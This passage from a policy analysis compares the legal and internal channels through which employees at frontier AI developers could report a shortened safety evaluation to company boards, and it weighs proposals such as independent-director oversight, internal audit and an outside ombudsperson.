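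**Sarbanes-Oxley's section 301** does not apply, because a shortened test is not an accounting matter. If the company had told investors that it completes every required test, the law would protect the researcher for reporting suspected fraud. A securities lawyer who learned of the suspected fraud might have to take the evidence to the chief legal officer. If the officer did not respond appropriately within a reasonable time, for which the rule sets no fixed deadline, the lawyer might have to take it to the directors.

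**Delaware law** gives the researcher no channel to the board and sets no deadline. A letter that reached the directors would make it riskier for them to do nothing. If no director learned of the test and a costly accident followed, shareholders could sue, but they would probably lose unless the board had made no real effort to stay informed about safety.

**European law** lets the researcher use the AI Office's reporting tool because the model is sold in Europe, but it does not protect someone on an American contract from retaliation. The AI Office receives the report first and has no duty to tell the company's board. A colleague at an Irish subsidiary with 50 workers could report internally and should have feedback by June 18, but the subsidiary would not have to tell a director either.

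**The UK champion rules** do not apply to AI developers. At a bank, the breach of the firm's own policy would be enough to justify a report. The whistleblowing team would normally see the report first, and the board might see it only as one of the cases counted in the annual report. But if the whistleblowing system failed, the regulators could ask a named person what they had done to prevent the failure.

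The researcher's best choice is probably the SB 53 channel, with a report that names the head of research and cites both the published framework and any company policy. The researcher could also use the Attorney General's hotline. But even if the researcher had reported on March 8, no route would have required anyone to tell a director before the launch.

Employees may also have reason not to start inside the company. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern, and quotes the National Whistleblower Center's advice that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially ones run by the legal department. This advice is sensible for someone who might lose their job, but if everyone followed it, directors would mostly hear about dangers from regulators and journalists.

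Most people seem to try the company first. AIWI looked at six publicly named AI whistleblowers and found that, as a group, they tried internal routes before outside ones. But people whose companies listened rarely become known as whistleblowers, so these cases can't show how often internal reports work.

### Which developers each route covers

The UK rules cover none of the large AI developers as such. The EU Directive covers any company in the EU with at least 50 workers, whoever owns it. The other routes vary more:

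| Developer | Sarbanes-Oxley | Delaware precedents bind the board | SB 53's channel | EU code's safety chapter | Published reporting policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes, for RSP breaches |
| OpenAI | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Alphabet | Yes, Alphabet's | Probably | Signed | No, only a code of conduct |
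| Meta | Yes | Yes, in its 2025 case | Probably | Not signed | No, only a code of conduct |
| Microsoft | Yes | No (Washington) | Unclear | Signed | Publishes case statistics |
| xAI | Yes, through SpaceX | No (SpaceX is in Texas) | Yes | Signed | No |

SB 53 is the hardest to apply from outside, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they use. LawAI's January 2026 list included only OpenAI and xAI. That same month, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as developers that California and EU rules govern. The second list is probably closer to the truth, since LawAI counted only what was public. Neither names Meta or Microsoft, although Kodama and Chen add "and others."

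SB 53 gives its reporting channel to employees of the developer, which may exclude Google DeepMind's London staff because a British subsidiary may not count as the developer. British law would protect them from retaliation for many safety reports, but outside finance it does not generally require employers to run a reporting channel or tell their boards about concerns. If evaluation researchers in California and London both reported that the same test had been shortened, the law might require only the California report to reach directors.

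A former xAI engineer in California has sued, alleging that the company fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

Developers outside the United States mostly rely on their own rules. Alibaba is the exception for accounting concerns, because it is listed in New York. Under its code of ethics, employees should report concerns to a compliance officer. Mistral says it has a whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel, but has not published the policy.

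### What the companies publish

AIWI's campaign has had some success. Its open call, *AI Companies*, sets out three levels of transparency. At Level 0 a company says it has a policy, at Level 1 it publishes the policy, and at Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports and retaliation complaints. When the campaign began, only OpenAI had reached Level 1. Anthropic published its policy on RSP breaches in December 2025, and no other leading developer appears to have followed. No leading developer has reached Level 2.

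The companies have been somewhat more willing to answer questions. In December 2025, Meta was the only one of five American companies that did not respond to the Future of Life Institute's survey, according to Fortune (2025). Meta answered the next survey, in 2026, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Google answered that nothing had changed, and the Chinese developer Z.ai again skipped the questions on whistleblowing.

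The institute graded each policy on 29 items for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI averaged 1.0, and the other four companies averaged 0.5 or less.

These scores are a rough guide at best. Google's score depends heavily on its own description of policies that outsiders cannot read. AIWI cites a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems that put Google in the bottom three. OpenAI got full marks for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, although AIWI could not find one in its policy. Anthropic got zero on the same item, although the RSP requires the recipients of a report about the RSO to include a director.

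None of the 29 items covers when directors learn of a report. Some come close, such as the one on whether an employee can appeal to a board committee, but a company could score well while its board heard almost nothing. All nine companies scored zero for measuring how well their systems work and for having an outsider certify them. Publishing such measurements is feasible. The institute cites Microsoft, which it did not grade, as a company that publishes whistleblowing statistics every year.

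In late 2025, Google DeepMind said in a Future of Life Institute survey that staff could report to a board member or board committee, among others. xAI listed its legal department, human resources, a manager and government authorities, and said its policy explicitly covered only violations of law. xAI's policy might therefore cover a concern about the shortened test only because SB 53 made following the framework a legal duty.

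Meta's plans are the most worrying for the researcher in the example. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a protocol for reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. All reports would go to an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. If the chief AI officer had approved the shortened test, the researcher's complaint would go to the person it was about. Meta's description doesn't mention any board member, though SB 53 would still require Meta to share the reports with its directors if it is a large frontier developer.

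A published policy may not persuade people to use the channel. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took the company's training on internal whistleblowing. The institute also marked down Meta's culture for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

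### Four proposals

A **safety counterpart to section 301** would require a committee of independent directors to set up and oversee a confidential channel for safety reports. It should cover every large developer, listed or not, because a rule limited to listed companies would not cover OpenAI. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this. The closest proposal is the "Right to Warn" letter's call for an anonymous process that reaches the board. Stephen Kohn and Sophie Luskin, of a whistleblower law firm, have stressed that the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act should make internal channels mandatory, according to AIWI.

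A company that already runs a hotline would need little more than some directors' time and a few expert advisers. The main objection is that section 301 lets the audit committee hand the work back to management. A version for safety concerns would need a deadline for showing directors the actual reports, perhaps a week, and a shorter one if a release is close. California could get most of this by amending SB 53, which already requires a reporting channel and the sharing of reports with directors.

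**A named independent director**, modeled on the UK champion, would be accountable for whether the channel works. No one appears to have proposed this in detail for AI developers. The role would take perhaps a few days of the director's time a month and require a budget for legal advice. A company could create it at any time by board resolution.

But the British champion answers to regulators who can fine senior managers, and American AI developers have no equivalent regulator. Without one, the role could easily become a formality. The conditions that the PRA put on Barclays suggest a partial substitute. The director could sign a public statement each year that they had seen every safety report about a senior executive, which would give them a reason to check.

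**An internal audit function** is the easiest route to trace to one author, since Schuett proposed it for frontier developers in 2023. The EU's code of practice gives a similar job to someone such as the head of internal audit, and California's governor asked state agencies in September 2026 to consider auditors inside AI companies. This route would work well for the shortened test, since an auditor could compare the test's logs with the framework and see that six days were missing. The auditor might find the problem without a whistleblower.

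It is also likely to be the most expensive proposal. Five people who understand model evaluations might cost $3 million a year at $600,000 each, and the company would rather have them building or testing models. Still, $3 million is only 0.6% of the $500 million in annual revenue above which SB 53 treats a developer as large. A more serious objection is that the audit team could come under management's influence, so its head would need the board's protection from dismissal and a private meeting with directors at least every quarter.

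Companies may get outside auditors sooner. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and Koch notes that the White House accord of September 2026 committed AI companies to partner with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding," which presumably means it can't be enforced in court. An auditor who visits once a year may also never meet the researcher who has a safety concern, so neither arrangement replaces a channel from employees to the board.

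**An outside ombudsperson** would take reports from staff, make preliminary inquiries and go to independent directors if management did not respond. The Boeing settlement has a similar arrangement, though Boeing's ombudsperson works inside the company. For AI, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes an independent oversight body that evaluators could turn to. The institute's index has an item called "Ombudsperson Channel," but it covers only whether an outside firm operates the hotline. Using an outside firm does not solve the problem if the firm forwards messages to Compliance.

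The ombudsperson would need a small technical staff and secure access to the company's systems. This would create a security risk, because an outsider would hold details of unreleased models and their weaknesses, but strict access rules would reduce it. AIWI's Third Opinion service avoids some of this risk by letting insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information, but it has no channel to a company's directors. The ombudsperson's independence is also doubtful if the company pays the fees and can end the contract, so the independent directors should hire the ombudsperson.

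### Swamped directors or screening by executives

Companies can reasonably say that directors should not read every complaint. Reviewing expense claims and disputes between managers would leave a board less time for dangerous models. Directors also have trouble judging technical disputes. Ganz and Koch point out that whoever receives a report about bioweapons must be able to understand it, check whether it is true and decide what to do. They were writing about California's attorney general, whose office was hiring an AI expert for this purpose, but their point applies equally to a board.

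The first worry looks smaller given typical reporting rates. At NAVEX's median rate, a company of 5,000 people gets about 80 reports of all kinds a year. If one in ten concerned the safety of a model, which is probably an overestimate, directors would see about two each quarter. The number could rise a lot if staff used the channel for every disagreement about a launch. A channel limited to breaches of the safety framework and serious dangers should be manageable, but one open to "any concern" would need more sorting.

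Directors' lack of expertise is a better reason to give them help than to keep reports from them. A committee can hire someone to explain an evaluation, as audit committees hire accountants. Many safety complaints also involve questions that require no scientific knowledge. For example, a director who knows nothing about biology can ask how long a test was supposed to run, how long it ran and who approved any change.

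Executives make good screeners in some ways because they know the models and can fix a problem the same afternoon. If the head of research had misread the schedule, the fastest solution would be to tell them. But if an executive has understood the warning and already rejected it, as OpenAI's executives had when they answered the two employees' emails in 2026, screening gives that executive a second chance to reject the same complaint. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raises a similar conflict about legal teams, which may have to defend the company against the person whose report they handle.

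Executives can therefore sort complaints, investigate most of them and add their own view, but they shouldn't be able to close a safety complaint about their own decision before an independent director has read it. For the shortened test, the chair of the safety committee would receive the researcher's original text, with the head of research's answer attached, while there was still time to finish the other six days.
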